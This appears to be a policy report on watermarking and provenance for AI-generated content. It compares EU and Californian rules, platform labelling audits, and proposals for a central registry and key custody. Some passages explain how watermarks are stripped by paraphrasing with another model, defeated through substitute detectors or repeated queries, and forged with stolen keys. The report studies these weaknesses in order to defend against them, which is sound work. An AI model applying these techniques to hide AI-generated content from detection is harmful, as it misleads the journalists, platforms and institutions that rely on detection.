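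The provider must also offer a free tool for checking its own output. SB 942 called this an "AI detection tool", and SB 1000 renamed it a "disclosure verification tool". Users must be able to upload a file or enter a web address, and to use the tool without visiting the provider's website. Providers may now rely on a qualifying tool from another company. California's law therefore allows OpenAI and Nvidia to share a detector, but doesn't require it.

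Providers may restrict access to prevent malicious use, but they may not demand more personal information than is strictly necessary. If Google relied on its portal to comply with the Act, it would have to justify making people sign in.

From 1 January 2027, the California Legislature requires large online platforms to detect provenance data that follows widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025) reports that platforms must show users this data, let them view or download it, and must not remove it. This should help Content Credentials survive uploads. The EU's Code, by contrast, only encourages platforms to preserve metadata.

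The platform duty is unlikely to cover SynthID, because Google controls the watermark's format. If someone posts a screenshot of a ChatGPT picture that has kept the watermark but lost its metadata, a social network could check for standard metadata, find none and still comply.

Services that host generative AI systems also face new duties in 2027. The Act will extend to makers of cameras and other recording devices on 1 January 2028, so that genuine photographs and recordings can carry standard information about where they came from.

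### Which functions the laws move

The laws leave most of the work with providers but limit some of their choices:

| Function | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Provider, which must mark its output | Provider, which must act if it knows that a licensee has made a system non-compliant |
| Watermark and key | Provider or its chosen supplier | Provider or its chosen supplier, within industry standards |
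| Detector | Provider, alone or with others; signatories must connect theirs | Provider or a third party; large platforms must also read standard provenance data |
| Updates | Provider, but signatories' new detectors must read old marks | Provider, which must consider users' feedback |
| Interpretation | Provider, which must explain the result clearly | Provider for its own tool; platforms for the data they display |

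Neither law creates a central body to hold keys or run a public detector, but the EU has a central regulator for many of the largest systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) generally makes the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor when the same company develops both the model and the product built on it. The Office also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. It would therefore normally supervise ChatGPT, while a national authority would usually supervise a start-up's product built on OpenAI's model.

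The AI Office can demand information, inspect premises and impose fines. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amended law, puts the maximum periodic penalty at 5% of average daily turnover for each day a breach continues. For a company with annual revenue of €10 billion, that would be about €1.4 million a day. Signatories must also give regulators access to their marking and detection systems on justified request.

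California enforces its rules through the courts. The state attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel can seek a penalty of $5,000 per violation (Mayer Brown, 2025). Each day counts as a separate violation, so a provider that failed to offer a detection tool for 30 days could owe $150,000 (TechInformed). The attorney general also receives reports about licensees that ignore a warning to bring an altered system back into compliance.

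The European Commission could take more control over how detectors connect. The 2026 regulation allows it to impose common rules for marking and detection if it finds a code of practice inadequate. It has judged the present Code adequate, so it can't use that power now. If it reversed that judgement, it could perhaps require every provider to use signposts or a common interface, but the regulation doesn't provide for an EU body to operate the detector.

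## What goes wrong when marks do not work across companies and platforms?

European and Californian law make each provider responsible for its own mark, but files rarely stay inside one company's products. People edit them with a second company's tool and post them on a third company's website, and a mark can disappear at each step. Even a mark that survives may go undetected, because most platforms and detectors check for only some kinds. Checking for all of them causes more false alarms.

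### A picture's route from ChatGPT to a journalist

Suppose someone makes a picture of a flooded street with ChatGPT, changes the sky with Meta's AI and posts the result on LinkedIn, where a journalist sees it.

ChatGPT adds Content Credentials and a SynthID watermark to the picture. But a company may not mark the output of all its products in the same way. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that OpenAI's video generator, Sora, attached Content Credentials to the newspaper's test video, while the version for software developers added neither credentials nor a visible watermark.

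When Meta's AI edits the picture, it produces a new file, and OpenAI's signed record is lost if the tool doesn't copy the Content Credentials across. The SynthID watermark might survive a change to the sky, but it may not if the tool redraws the whole picture. Meta also adds its own marks, including a hidden watermark named Content Seal, according to EBU Spotlight (2026), a site of the European Broadcasting Union. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, reported in March 2026 that Meta also wrote a plain metadata tag into its pictures, whereas OpenAI and Google used Content Credentials.

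LinkedIn then has to detect one of these marks. At the time of IPTC's report, LinkedIn read Content Credentials but not Meta's tag, so it probably would not have labelled the edited picture. Instagram apparently did the reverse. LinkedIn would have labelled the original picture from ChatGPT and Instagram would not, but editing it with Meta's AI could have reversed those results.

If LinkedIn has also removed the metadata, the journalist has only the watermarks to check. Google's portal or OpenAI's tool could find SynthID. Only Meta's detector, which opened to the public in summer 2026 and is separate from its open-source tools, could find Content Seal. TikTok has previewed a fourth detector, for pictures and videos made with ByteDance's tools. A journalist who tries only one of the four may learn half of the picture's history, or none of it.

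Even the right detector can miss a picture that has been handled in ordinary ways. EBU Spotlight found that Google's detector missed a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI picture. It also cites a July Reuters test in which Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own pictures after cropping. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could remove the signal.

Asking a chatbot whether content is AI-generated is no substitute for using a detector. In tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, Gemini recognised Google's own pictures five times out of five. But The Decoder reports that ChatGPT missed 92% of the Sora videos and told the user in only 2.5% of tests that it couldn't detect AI content.

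Most journalists can't test a suspicious paragraph of text for a watermark without approval. Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, quotes Scott Aaronson, who proposed the original text watermark, as "gratified" that the law passed but "disappointed" that the public lacks effective detectors.

### What a second model does to a text watermark

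Watermarks in text are also damaged the most by a second company's tool. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025) measured this damage with a two-step experiment.

Gemma 2, an open model from Google, answered each of 250 prompts twice, once with SynthID-Text and once without. The prompts came from a collection of web text, and each answer was at most 200 tokens long. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in 82.0% of the marked passages.

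The researchers then had Qwen2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, paraphrase all 500 passages. They told it to keep the information, the order of ideas and the approximate length. Qwen paraphrased each passage twice, once while adding the green-list watermark of Kirchenbauer and colleagues and once without any watermark. This produced four groups of 250 paraphrases. The researchers ran both detectors on every group, with each threshold set to give about 1% false positives:

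| Gemma's passage | Qwen's paraphrase | SynthID found | Green-list mark found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | Marked | 4.8% | 43.2% |
| Marked | Unmarked | 6.8% | 0.8% |
| Unmarked | Marked | 0.8% | 39.2% |
| Unmarked | Unmarked | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The detector found SynthID in about 205 of the 250 marked passages before the paraphrase, and in 12 or 17 afterwards. The rewording caused nearly all of this loss, since SynthID disappeared almost as often when Qwen added no mark of its own. A paraphrase leaves few of the five-token runs that SynthID-Text depends on.

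Qwen's own mark was detectable in only about 40% of the paraphrases that carried it. The passages were short, and Qwen had little freedom to choose its words because it had to preserve somebody else's content. The detector used a lenient threshold, a z-score of 1.91, and would have found the mark in fewer paraphrases at the threshold of 4 that Kirchenbauer and colleagues use.

The experiment used small open models and a single instruction, so the exact percentages may not apply to Gemini or ChatGPT. The loss of SynthID does seem typical, though. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) reports that paraphrasing removed the mark from 58 of 59 texts in which the detector had found SynthID.

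A shared watermark would solve only part of this problem. If Gemma and Qwen had used the same technique and key, one detector could have found Qwen's new mark in perhaps 40% of the paraphrases. Detection would have shown that some AI had handled the text, but not that Gemma wrote the first version. The two models also split text into tokens differently, which makes a shared key harder to arrange.

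A watermark test can also attribute too much of a text to the last tool used on it. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, notes that Claude's watermark can mark text that Claude only proofread, which the Act exempts from marking. So a person who writes an email and asks Claude to correct it may send a marked email. If ChatGPT wrote the email and Claude reworked it, a test might find Claude's mark but not OpenAI's.

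Pictures and video are much less fragile. Nemecek and colleagues also tested each type of watermark against one or two routine edits, again at a false positive rate of about 1%:

| Watermark | Edit | Found before | Found after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | Paraphrase | 86.6% | 6.4% |
| Meta's AudioSeal | Playback 25% faster | 100% | 2.8% |
| Meta's AudioSeal | Added noise | 100% | 93.4% |
| Meta's PixelSeal (images) | JPEG compression | 100% | 100% |
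| Meta's VideoSeal | Playback 25% faster | 100% | 100% |
| Meta's VideoSeal | Added noise | 100% | 97.8% |

The result for faster audio is no better than guessing, because the detector also flagged 3.2% of unmarked clips at that speed. None of these tests sent a picture through another company's image generator, which could damage the watermark more than compression does. But a picture that people only share and compress should usually keep its watermark. If it appears without a label, it's more likely that the platform didn't look for the watermark or didn't show what it found.

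### Why platforms miss marks that are there

In October 2025 The Washington Post posted a video made with Sora on eight social platforms. All eight removed the Content Credentials. Only YouTube gave users any notice, which appeared in a description they had to click to open and read "Altered or synthetic content", without mentioning AI.

The online publication Indicator, which investigates digital deception, ran a larger test the same month. It published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own AI tool. Google and Meta often failed to label content that their own tools had made, so owning both the generator and the platform evidently did not ensure labelling.

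Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that hadn't improved.

IPTC's account of the audit explains much of this. It shows which generators' content three of the platforms recognised:

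| Platform | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pinterest | Yes | No | Yes |
| Instagram | Apparently not | Apparently not | Some images |

LinkedIn and Pinterest each missed one company out of three, which fits their scores of 67%. Pinterest could read OpenAI's Content Credentials but not the more complex version Google used. Instagram seemed to ignore C2PA's metadata, even though its owner, Meta, sits on C2PA's steering committee.

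None of these failures involved a secret key. Content Credentials and IPTC's tag are public formats that any platform can read. IPTC recommends that AI companies write both into every file. If they had done so, all three platforms in the table could have labelled more of the test images without changing their own software.

Platforms have changed some of their practices since the March audit. In May, YouTube began adding labels automatically, even when a creator doesn't disclose the use of AI. EMARKETER's *YouTube’s automatic AI labels test creator, advertiser trust as AI content floods* reports that creators can dispute a label unless the video came from Google's own tools or carries C2PA metadata confirming that AI made all of it. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* that X is testing an automatic way to detect and tag AI posts.

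In December, Instagram gave creators more of the responsibility for labelling AI content (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*). Weak evidence suggests that creators often don't label. Resemble AI flagged 3,379 advertising files on Facebook and Instagram as containing AI media and found a disclosure on two of them (Rijo, 2026, *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*). The company sells detection software, and its finding depends on that software having flagged the files correctly.

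California's platform duty should force some improvement from January 2027, at least for pictures that still have their metadata.

### More detectors, more false alarms

The journalist with the flood picture could try every company's detector instead of guessing, but this would raise the chance of a false alarm, as does the common interface in the EU's Code. If n independent detectors each wrongly flag 1% of unmarked items, the chance that at least one flags a given unmarked item is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is 9.6% for ten detectors and 18.2% for twenty, or about 960 and 1,820 out of 10,000 essays written without AI.

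Assuming independence is reasonable for text watermarks with separate keys, because each key favours different words. If the detectors tended to make mistakes on the same passages, the total error rate would be lower. Even without independence, the total for twenty detectors can't exceed 20%, the sum of their separate rates.

Even if one of the twenty companies did mark a passage, there is a 17.4% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁹) that at least one of the other nineteen detectors also flags it. The journalist would then have two or more companies to choose from and no obvious way to tell which result was wrong.

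To keep the total rate of wrong flags at 1% with twenty detectors, each one must wrongly flag only about 0.05% of unmarked items. In the green-list example of a 200-word passage, a detector with a 1% rate flags passages with at least 117 favoured words, and one with a 0.05% rate flags those with at least 124. If marked passages contain 124 favoured words on average, a detector working alone at the 1% rate would catch about 86% of marked passages, but at the 0.05% rate it would catch only about 53%.

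Strong image watermarks can more easily meet a stricter detection threshold. PixelSeal hides a 256-bit message, and Nemecek and colleagues counted a picture as marked if at least 148 bits matched, for a false positive rate of about 1%. Lowering that rate to 0.05% would require 155 matching bits. In their small test with heavy noise, all five pictures would still have passed, since the worst had 157 matching bits.

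A single website that sent each file to all twenty detectors and returned one answer would save the journalist a lot of time, but the file would still go through twenty tests, each with its own chance of error. The website also couldn't require a match from two detectors before reporting a mark, because each detector looks for a different watermark and a marked file would normally set off only one. Running the same detector again on the same passage would repeat the same mistake.

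The website's operator could reduce the errors by getting every provider to apply a stricter threshold, or to return scores that the operator could judge by a common rule. Either way, the providers would give up some control over what counts as a positive result. The operator could instead run fewer tests by using a label in the file or a central registry that identifies the right detector.

### Content that nobody marked

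Even if all twenty detectors find no mark, the item may still be AI-generated, because some AI content never had one. In August 2026, soon after the European and Californian duties began, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS surveyed the detectors that AI companies offered. Indicator reports that they found detectors for six of thirteen companies and fooled all but one. Some of the other seven may have been relying on the EU's later deadline for existing systems.

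Nemecek and colleagues argue that the first company to mark its output risks losing users to competitors that don't. They cite a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI withheld an earlier text watermark partly because it expected a backlash from users. A law that applies to every provider weakens the incentive to leave output unmarked, since customers have fewer unmarked products to switch to.

Downloadable models are harder to cover. The EU's AI Act exempts some open-source software from its rules, but Nemecek and colleagues note that this software must still comply with the duty to mark AI-generated content. Regulators can therefore pursue a company that offers an unmarked system, but they would have much more trouble finding a person who downloads a model, turns off the watermark and runs the copy at home.

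An unmarked model can also remove other companies' marks, as Qwen did in the two-step experiment. Someone who wants to hide their use of Gemini may therefore only need to reword the text with a free model on a laptop.

Differences between regions have a similar effect. Suppose a student in São Paulo drafts an essay with Claude and has ChatGPT reword it. Anthropic marks the draft, but the rewording probably removes that mark, and OpenAI doesn't mark ChatGPT's text in Brazil. If an eligible user in Lisbon did the same, the essay could carry OpenAI's watermark. A university that received both essays might detect AI use only in the Lisbon essay, and the essays may not show where they were written.

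Partial labelling may also mislead people about unlabelled content. Nemecek and colleagues cite an experiment by the psychologist Gordon Pennycook and others, in which warnings on some false headlines made readers more likely to believe those without warnings. If the same applies to AI labels, Instagram users who saw labels on the 15 images in the March audit might have become more confident that the other 90 were real. Nemecek and colleagues treat this as a reason for enforceable standards. It could equally be a reason for platforms to explain that an image without a label may still be AI-generated.

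### The case for different watermarks

Despite these problems, there are good reasons not to make every company use the same watermark. Text watermarking in particular is still improving, and trying competing methods gives researchers a chance to find a better method. For example, *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) describes a watermark for mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token through only a few of their many internal sub-networks. As part of its test, the detector reconstructs which sub-networks each token passed through.

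The paper's experiment paraphrased text with the same Qwen model that Nemecek and colleagues used. After paraphrasing, the detector still found the watermark in 34.9% of passages from one model and 57.0% from another, while flagging at most 1.1% of paraphrased unmarked text. The two experiments used different source models and texts, so the gap between these results and SynthID's 6.8% may partly reflect the test conditions. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that regulators would be unwise to commit everyone to one text watermark now.

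Variety also limits shared flaws. If researchers find a way to erase one company's watermark, companies that use a different method may be unaffected. However, the number of companies is a poor guide to the variety of methods. Claude and Gemini have separate keys, so a thief who stole one could not use it to forge the other's mark. But both use a form of SynthID-Text, so a paraphrase that erases one watermark will probably erase the other. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' method has a different design but much the same weakness, because it also depends on the preceding words. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* found that none of that method's detected marks survived a paraphrase.

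Using a variety of watermarks gives less protection against people who can choose their tools. A propagandist can pick the generator with the weakest watermark, or one with none, so stronger watermarks elsewhere don't help. Variety mainly helps people who aren't trying to hide anything, such as a newspaper checking a picture that its owner posted without a label. If one company's watermark is broken, they can still read the others.

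These advantages apply to secret watermarks and their keys, so they don't justify the mismatched metadata in the March audit. Anyone can delete Content Credentials or IPTC's tag, so LinkedIn and Instagram gain no security by reading different metadata. AI companies and platforms could agree on common metadata and a common format for detection results, while each AI company kept its own watermark.

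## What would a single organisation do better?

A single organisation could save the journalist with the flood picture from having to search for the right detector. It could also guard the keys of companies with little experience of doing so, keep detecting a company's watermarks after the company closes, and decide when everyone moves to a new version. In the most centralised arrangement, AI companies would still run their own generators, but one body would hold the secrets, run the detectors, schedule the updates and explain the results.

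### Srinivasan's proposal

Srinivasan, then a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, proposed a trusted watermarking organisation in January 2024. It would set standards and keep a public registry of watermarked models, so users could find every known detector and query them all at once. It would also support the detectors, and how much support they needed would depend on whether they had to stay secret.

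If a detection method could be published without making the watermark easier to remove or forge, anyone could run the test, and the organisation would do little beyond keeping the registry. For methods that must stay secret, Srinivasan describes two arrangements. Developers could run their own detectors, with the organisation taking them over only when a developer closed or stopped offering a model, or the organisation could run the detectors from the start. Developers would then have to share sensitive details of their watermarks, and sometimes the AI model too, because some image detectors work by reversing the steps the model took to make the picture. Srinivasan expects developers to want "iron-clad guarantees" of secrecy.

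Either users or developers could pay to run the detectors. Charging users per query would discourage attackers from testing many variants of a file. At one cent per query, an attack that needed 100,000 queries would cost $1,000, while a reporter checking ten pictures would pay ten cents. A share of the fees might also persuade open-source developers to register. If the public ought to have free or cheap access, developers could pay dues instead, which would stop them from leaving others to cover the cost of detecting their old models' output. Europe's Code and California's law have made free detection the norm, so dues now look more practical than fees.

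Srinivasan suggests that policymakers could require the organisation to report on its operations to a regulator or the public, especially if it held secrets. They could also ban it from storing or selling the files people submit.

The model for this is ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, a non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain name system. That system is the directory that turns a name such as example.org into the numerical address of a computer. Governments, companies, technical experts and internet users all take part in ICANN's policymaking. Other organisations run most of the directory, including the part for names ending in .com. A watermark registry would resemble this arrangement quite closely. Running detectors would be more intrusive, because the organisation would be judging individual files.

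Srinivasan wants each model to have its own watermark, even with a central organisation. A positive result can then identify the model, which a watermark shared by all models could not do. Many developers also don't have to guard the same secret, and someone who breaks one watermark doesn't break them all. That protection would be much weaker if the organisation stored every model's secrets together.

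### One place to ask

A single organisation could give everyone one place to check a suspicious file. It could also set every detector's threshold by a common rule, to limit the false alarms that add up when a tool uses many detectors.

But the need for one place to check files is a good argument for a common website and only a weak one for giving one organisation all the keys. Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms*, propose an "aggregator", a tool that sends a file to each company's detector and combines the answers. They suggest that a business, a non-profit organisation, an international regulator or the AI companies themselves could run it. It would cover only the most widely used generators, which they consider good enough because a few systems are likely to dominate the market. Companies could also agree on a common rule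 for thresholds without giving up their keys.

### One custodian and one query limit

A start-up that sells an image generator may have no specialist in protecting keys. An expert custodian could restrict access and replace keys regularly. If ten companies each have a 1% chance of losing their key in a given year, they would lose an average of one key every ten years. If a custodian held all ten keys and had a 0.2% chance of a break-in each year, the average loss would fall to one key every fifty years, although a single break-in would compromise all ten.

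However, a company normally needs its key to add the watermark. A text watermark affects the choice of every word, so the company must either keep a copy of the key or let the custodian take part in generating every sentence. If the company keeps a copy, the key can be stolen from either place, and the yearly risk to each key rises from 1% to about 1.2%. For images, the custodian could run the encoder, but every new picture would then have to pass through its servers. It could instead hold only the decoder, but a stolen decoder would still help an attacker remove marks. Central custody makes most sense once a company has stopped generating content, because the custodian can then hold the only copy of the key.

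Central control may also make query limits more effective. If two detectors for the same watermark each allow 100 tests a day, an attacker can run 200. The public can already check OpenAI's pictures with both Google's portal and OpenAI's own tool. A single operator could count every query, though Google and OpenAI could do much the same by sharing their counts.

A second detector is much less useful to an attacker when companies use different keys. Claude's text detector, for example, doesn't help an attacker remove ChatGPT's watermark. A central limit on queries also doesn't stop an attacker from practising elsewhere. Gowal and colleagues explain that an attacker can train a substitute detector and use it to design changes that may also fool the real one. They warn that openly releasing a similar watermarking model can make this easier. Attackers can also get around the limit by opening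 several accounts or stealing one from a fact-checker, because Europe's Code doesn't allow signatories to limit fact-checkers' queries.

### Content from companies that have closed

AI-generated pictures and articles continue to circulate after the company that made the model closes. Srinivasan therefore asks policymakers to decide in advance who will take over detection. Europe's Code requires a closing company to hand its detector to regulators, but the public may still lose access. A permanent organisation could keep the detector available to the public.

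To detect older watermarks in text, the organisation would need more than the key. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (Phan, Dang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a text detector may depend on the original tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. If a later tokenizer splits the words differently, the detector may miss the watermark even with the old key. The organisation would also need the old threshold and any stored examples that the detector uses to judge a score.

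A company could run its own detector while it was in business and deposit a sealed copy with the organisation, updated with every new version, for release if the company closed. A newsroom would want somebody to test the copy periodically, since a failed company may have no engineers left to repair it. Money would still be a problem. Gowal and colleagues expect platforms and search engines to run detectors on most of the content shared on the web, so a popular model's old detector could remain expensive to run for years after its maker stopped paying dues.

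### One body to hold to account

A student whose essay has been wrongly flagged would have one body to complain to. That body could publish its error rates, correct mistakes and open its records to one regulator. Phan and colleagues recommend recording the detector version, the data behind its threshold and its known failures, so that others can reproduce a decision. A single organisation could require the same records for every watermark.

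A single organisation would have many complaints about wrong flags to answer. In an example from Phan and colleagues, only 0.1% of the screened documents carry a watermark, and wrong flags slightly outnumber correct ones.

Having only one organisation to blame doesn't guarantee that anyone can make it improve. If it performed badly, users and AI companies could not switch to a competitor, so a regulator or court would need the power to inspect it, fine it or replace its managers. ICANN has faced political pressure despite its broad membership. Responsibility would also remain divided in Europe, where an AI company is legally responsible for its marks even if it relies on another supplier. If a mark went undetected, the company and the central organisation could disagree about whether the mark or the detector was at fault.

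### A working detector before release

A registry can list only detectors that exist. Knott and colleagues, who include the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, propose requiring them by law. Anyone developing a generative model for public use would have to demonstrate a reliable detector for its output before release, and then offer the detector free. The duty would fall on the developer of the underlying model, because the same detector should work for the many products built on it.

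The developer could use logging instead of a watermark. Testers would run the detector on human and AI-generated content that was not in its training data. The law would let those interpreting it set the acceptable error rates and revise them as attacks improved.

Much would depend on those rates. OpenAI's text detector misses most edited passages, so a strict standard for edited text might keep ChatGPT off the market, while a lenient one might allow a detector that any student could defeat.

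Knott and colleagues expect open-source tools and public research funding to limit the cost for small companies. They accept that open-source models would be harder to police. Most of these models are modifications of a few well-known ones, whose licences could pass the duty on to anyone who modifies them. A state-backed propaganda group would probably ignore the licences.

This proposal needs an authority to judge the tests, but not a central detector or keyholder. The authority wouldn't have to run the tests itself. Nemecek and colleagues cite medical devices in the United States, where accredited laboratories can run the tests and the regulator reviews the device before it goes on sale.

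Europe has adopted part of the idea. Dino Pedreschi, one of Knott's co-authors, was a vice-chair of the group that drafted the Code's rules for providers. The law requires detectable output, but the Code only encourages model developers to provide a detector before the model goes on the market. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), the Code's second draft would also have required an openly readable watermark in audio, images and video. In the final version, such a watermark is one of several ways to connect detectors.

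Google's portal is the closest thing to a single place where people can check content for a watermark. Simons notes that before it opened to everyone, people had to use Gemini or OpenAI's website. But the portal covers only companies that use SynthID, and Google makes some of the content that the portal checks. Srinivasan wanted a separate organisation with many kinds of members. No organisation appears to combine the registry, custody and oversight that Srinivasan proposed.

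### Replacing a key step by step

An organisation in charge of updates would have to replace keys without losing the ability to read old marks. ICANN has just made a comparable change to its root key, a cryptographic key that computers use to confirm that entries in the domain name directory are genuine. *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, by IANA, the ICANN service that maintains the directory's top level, calls replacing this key a rollover. The table compares the latest rollover with the steps a watermark key would need.

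| Step | ICANN's root key | A watermark key |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Generate the new key | Generate the new key and test the watermark |
| Publish or install early | 11 January 2025 | Add the key to every detector |
| Notify | Updated guidance on 11 August 2026 | Tell platforms, newsrooms and other users |
| Switch | 11 October 2026 | Start marking new content with the new key |
| Retire | Revoke the old key on 11 January 2027 | Stop marking with the old key, but keep detecting it |

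Engineers should run the tests before any public content carries the new mark. They would measure false alarms on unmarked writing in many languages and check that the detector could still read old marks. For images, a newly trained encoder may take the place of a new key, and mistakes there are especially serious because pictures already marked can't be recalled.

Detectors must receive a new key before the generators use it, or the newest content will test negative. ICANN allowed 21 months between publishing its new key and using it. IANA explains that many systems automatically trust a new root key after it has appeared in the directory for a period under the old key's signature. A watermark operator would need a different method, because anyone who received an ordinary watermark key could forge marks with it. If users send their files to an online detector, the operator can install the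 new key there without distributing it.

ICANN can do without the old key soon after the switch, because computers keep an old copy of the directory's key list for no more than two days. A marked picture, however, may circulate for decades, so Phan and colleagues recommend a permanent record of each version of a watermark, including its key, its period of use and the models it supports.

Keeping old keys means running more tests, which produces more false alarms. At the threshold of 4 used in the green-list example, one key wrongly flags about 3 in 100,000 unmarked passages. After ten years of yearly changes, a detector trying all ten keys would wrongly flag about 30 in 100,000. With monthly changes, it would have 120 keys and wrongly flag about 360. Changing keys frequently limits how much content depends on any one key, but it makes old passages harder to check.

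A stolen key needs different treatment from a retired one. *PP-Mark* (2026), which presents a publicly verifiable image watermark, recommends numbering each key's period of use and recording that number in the file's metadata. If a key is stolen, its owner adds it to a public revocation list, and detectors then reject all marks from that key's period but still accept marks from other periods.

Revoking a stolen key stops the thief's forgeries from passing, but it also discards genuine evidence. Suppose a key has been in use since January and someone steals it in June. The watermark alone doesn't show whether a picture was marked in March or by the thief in July. But a newspaper that checked the picture in March could use the signed record available under Europe's Code to show that the same file tested positive before the theft.

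### One timetable for everyone

A single organisation could set a common timetable for updates, which would help platforms that run downloaded detectors from many companies. They could install all the new versions on one date instead of following each company's schedule. If researchers broke a method that several companies used, the organisation could tell them all to replace it. It could also keep one history of versions, so that a court in 2036 could find out which key a company had used ten years earlier.

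The drawback is that everyone has to be ready for a change on the same day. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, reports that ICANN completed its October switch to a new root-zone key as planned but was looking into reports of affected systems. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found no major disruption, but did find an administrator whose older servers had stopped delivering some email and a user whose router recognised only the old key.

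A missed watermark update would be harder to notice than an email outage, which people complain about. A detector without the new key would keep running but report that new AI-generated pictures had no watermark.

The slowest participants would also affect the pace. A 21-month transition may suit a planned change of root key, but it would be far too long if attackers had already learned to forge a watermark. Companies with a better method might have to wait for the next common date, and companies with no security problem would have to repeat their tests because another company had one. People running downloaded models could ignore the timetable.

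Companies could get many of the benefits by agreeing on a minimum notice period and a common format for version records, while each choosing when to change its watermark. Platforms would have to install updates more often, but if the first company's new watermark turned out to be faulty, the others could postpone their changes until engineers had found the cause.

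## What happens when a single key, detector or operator fails?

A stolen key casts doubt on everything a company has marked with it, whereas an outage only delays checks. If one organisation holds every key and runs every detector, either failure affects the whole market at once. Twenty separate organisations are very unlikely to fail together, but at least one of them is much more likely to fail than a single organisation would be, and the average amount of content affected can be the same.

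### Six kinds of failure

| Failure | Content already marked | New content |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals the key | Genuine marks look the same as forgeries | Reliable once the company switches to a new key |
| The detector answers wrongly | Marks are intact, so a repaired detector can test them again | The same |
| The detector goes offline | Nobody can check it until the service returns | The company can still mark it, but nobody can check it |
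| An update damages the encoder | Not affected | Carries a faulty mark permanently |
| An employee abuses their access | Depends on whether the employee copies the key or falsifies results | At risk until somebody notices |
| The operator closes | Unreadable unless another organisation has the key and detector | Companies that relied on the operator have no detector |

Someone who steals a watermarking key can make real photographs look AI-generated. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, warns of "reversal" attacks, which make authentic content look synthetic or synthetic content look authentic. A thief could add an AI company's watermark to a real photograph of police violence, and the company's detector would report that AI had probably made or edited it. The theft would also help people deny correct results. A politician who had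 published an AI-generated picture could blame a forger for the watermark, and the company might be unable to prove otherwise.

Gleichauf and Geer (2024), in *Digital Watermarks Are Not Ready for Large Language Models*, argue that a stolen secret does more damage to a watermarking system than to a digital signature system. In a signature system, a root key certifies the keys below it, and its owner usually keeps it offline. If someone steals a lower key, only the signatures that depend on it become untrustworthy. A watermark, they argue, relies on a secret algorithm, so a compromise discredits every mark its owner has issued. This seems too pessimistic about text. SynthID-Text's algorithm is public and only the key is secret, so if a company changed its key every year, a stolen key would discredit only that year's marks. The argument fits image watermarks better, because their trained encoder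 and decoder are the secret.

A detector can fail without being attacked. If an engineer mistakenly lowered the threshold in the green-list example from 4 to 3, the detector would wrongly flag about 120 in 100,000 unmarked passages instead of 3. A university that tested 10,000 essays written without AI would then flag about 12, when it would normally flag none. The university could retest the essays after the threshold was corrected, but it might already have punished the students.

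Users may not notice such an error, because the detector still gives answers. Gleichauf and Geer cite "no silent failure" as a basic rule of security design. They point out that checking another party's watermark requires asking that party, which may be compromised or corrupt. A second detector under separate management would help, since conflicting answers would at least reveal a problem. Newsrooms could also test a detector with files whose origin they already know.

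An outage leaves the watermarks intact, but Young and colleagues warn that an attacker could overload a checking service just before a disinformation campaign. A central website would be an obvious target before an election. If companies ran separate detectors, most checks would continue when one failed, but an attacker who had made a fake with one company's tool would only need to disable that company's detector. Downloaded detectors would keep working, although distributing the software makes a watermark easier to attack.

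Damage from a faulty encoder is the hardest to repair. Google marked about 100 billion images and videos between August 2023 and May 2026, or roughly 100 million a day. At that rate, an encoder that wrote unreadable marks for a week would leave 700 million files that no later detector could recognise by their watermark. If Google's partners used the same encoder, their files would have the same fault. Google could limit the damage by first trying each new encoder on 1% of its output, so that a week-long fault would affect about 7 million files.

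A dishonest employee with legitimate access could copy the key, mark chosen files or change the detector's results, and then delete the evidence. Fox-IT's *Black Tulip* (2012), a Dutch security company's report on a break-in at the certificate company DigiNotar, recommends giving conflicting duties to different people and keeping logs on separate machines. In a watermarking company, the employee who can use the key shouldn't also control the record of its use. The company could also split the key among several custodians, so that none of them could use it alone.

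A central operator shutting down would do more harm than one company shutting down, because the public could lose the ability to check content from all twenty companies while they kept generating more.

### Removing and forging marks without the key

People can also defeat a watermark without breaking into any system. Cao describes an arms race in which researchers have removed watermarks from images while keeping the images visually consistent. Young and colleagues expect the most capable attackers, such as states, to defeat watermarks, signed metadata and fingerprints, even when companies use the best available versions.

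Ordinary editing can be enough for text and audio, as the paraphrasing and playback tests by Nemecek and colleagues showed.

Gleichauf and Geer think deliberate attackers with access to a detector will succeed if they keep trying. Young and colleagues advise companies to add safeguards, such as several watermarks or unique keys, before they open a detector to the public. If a company restricts access instead, it has to protect its keys and thresholds and control who can use the detector, as Nemecek and colleagues point out.

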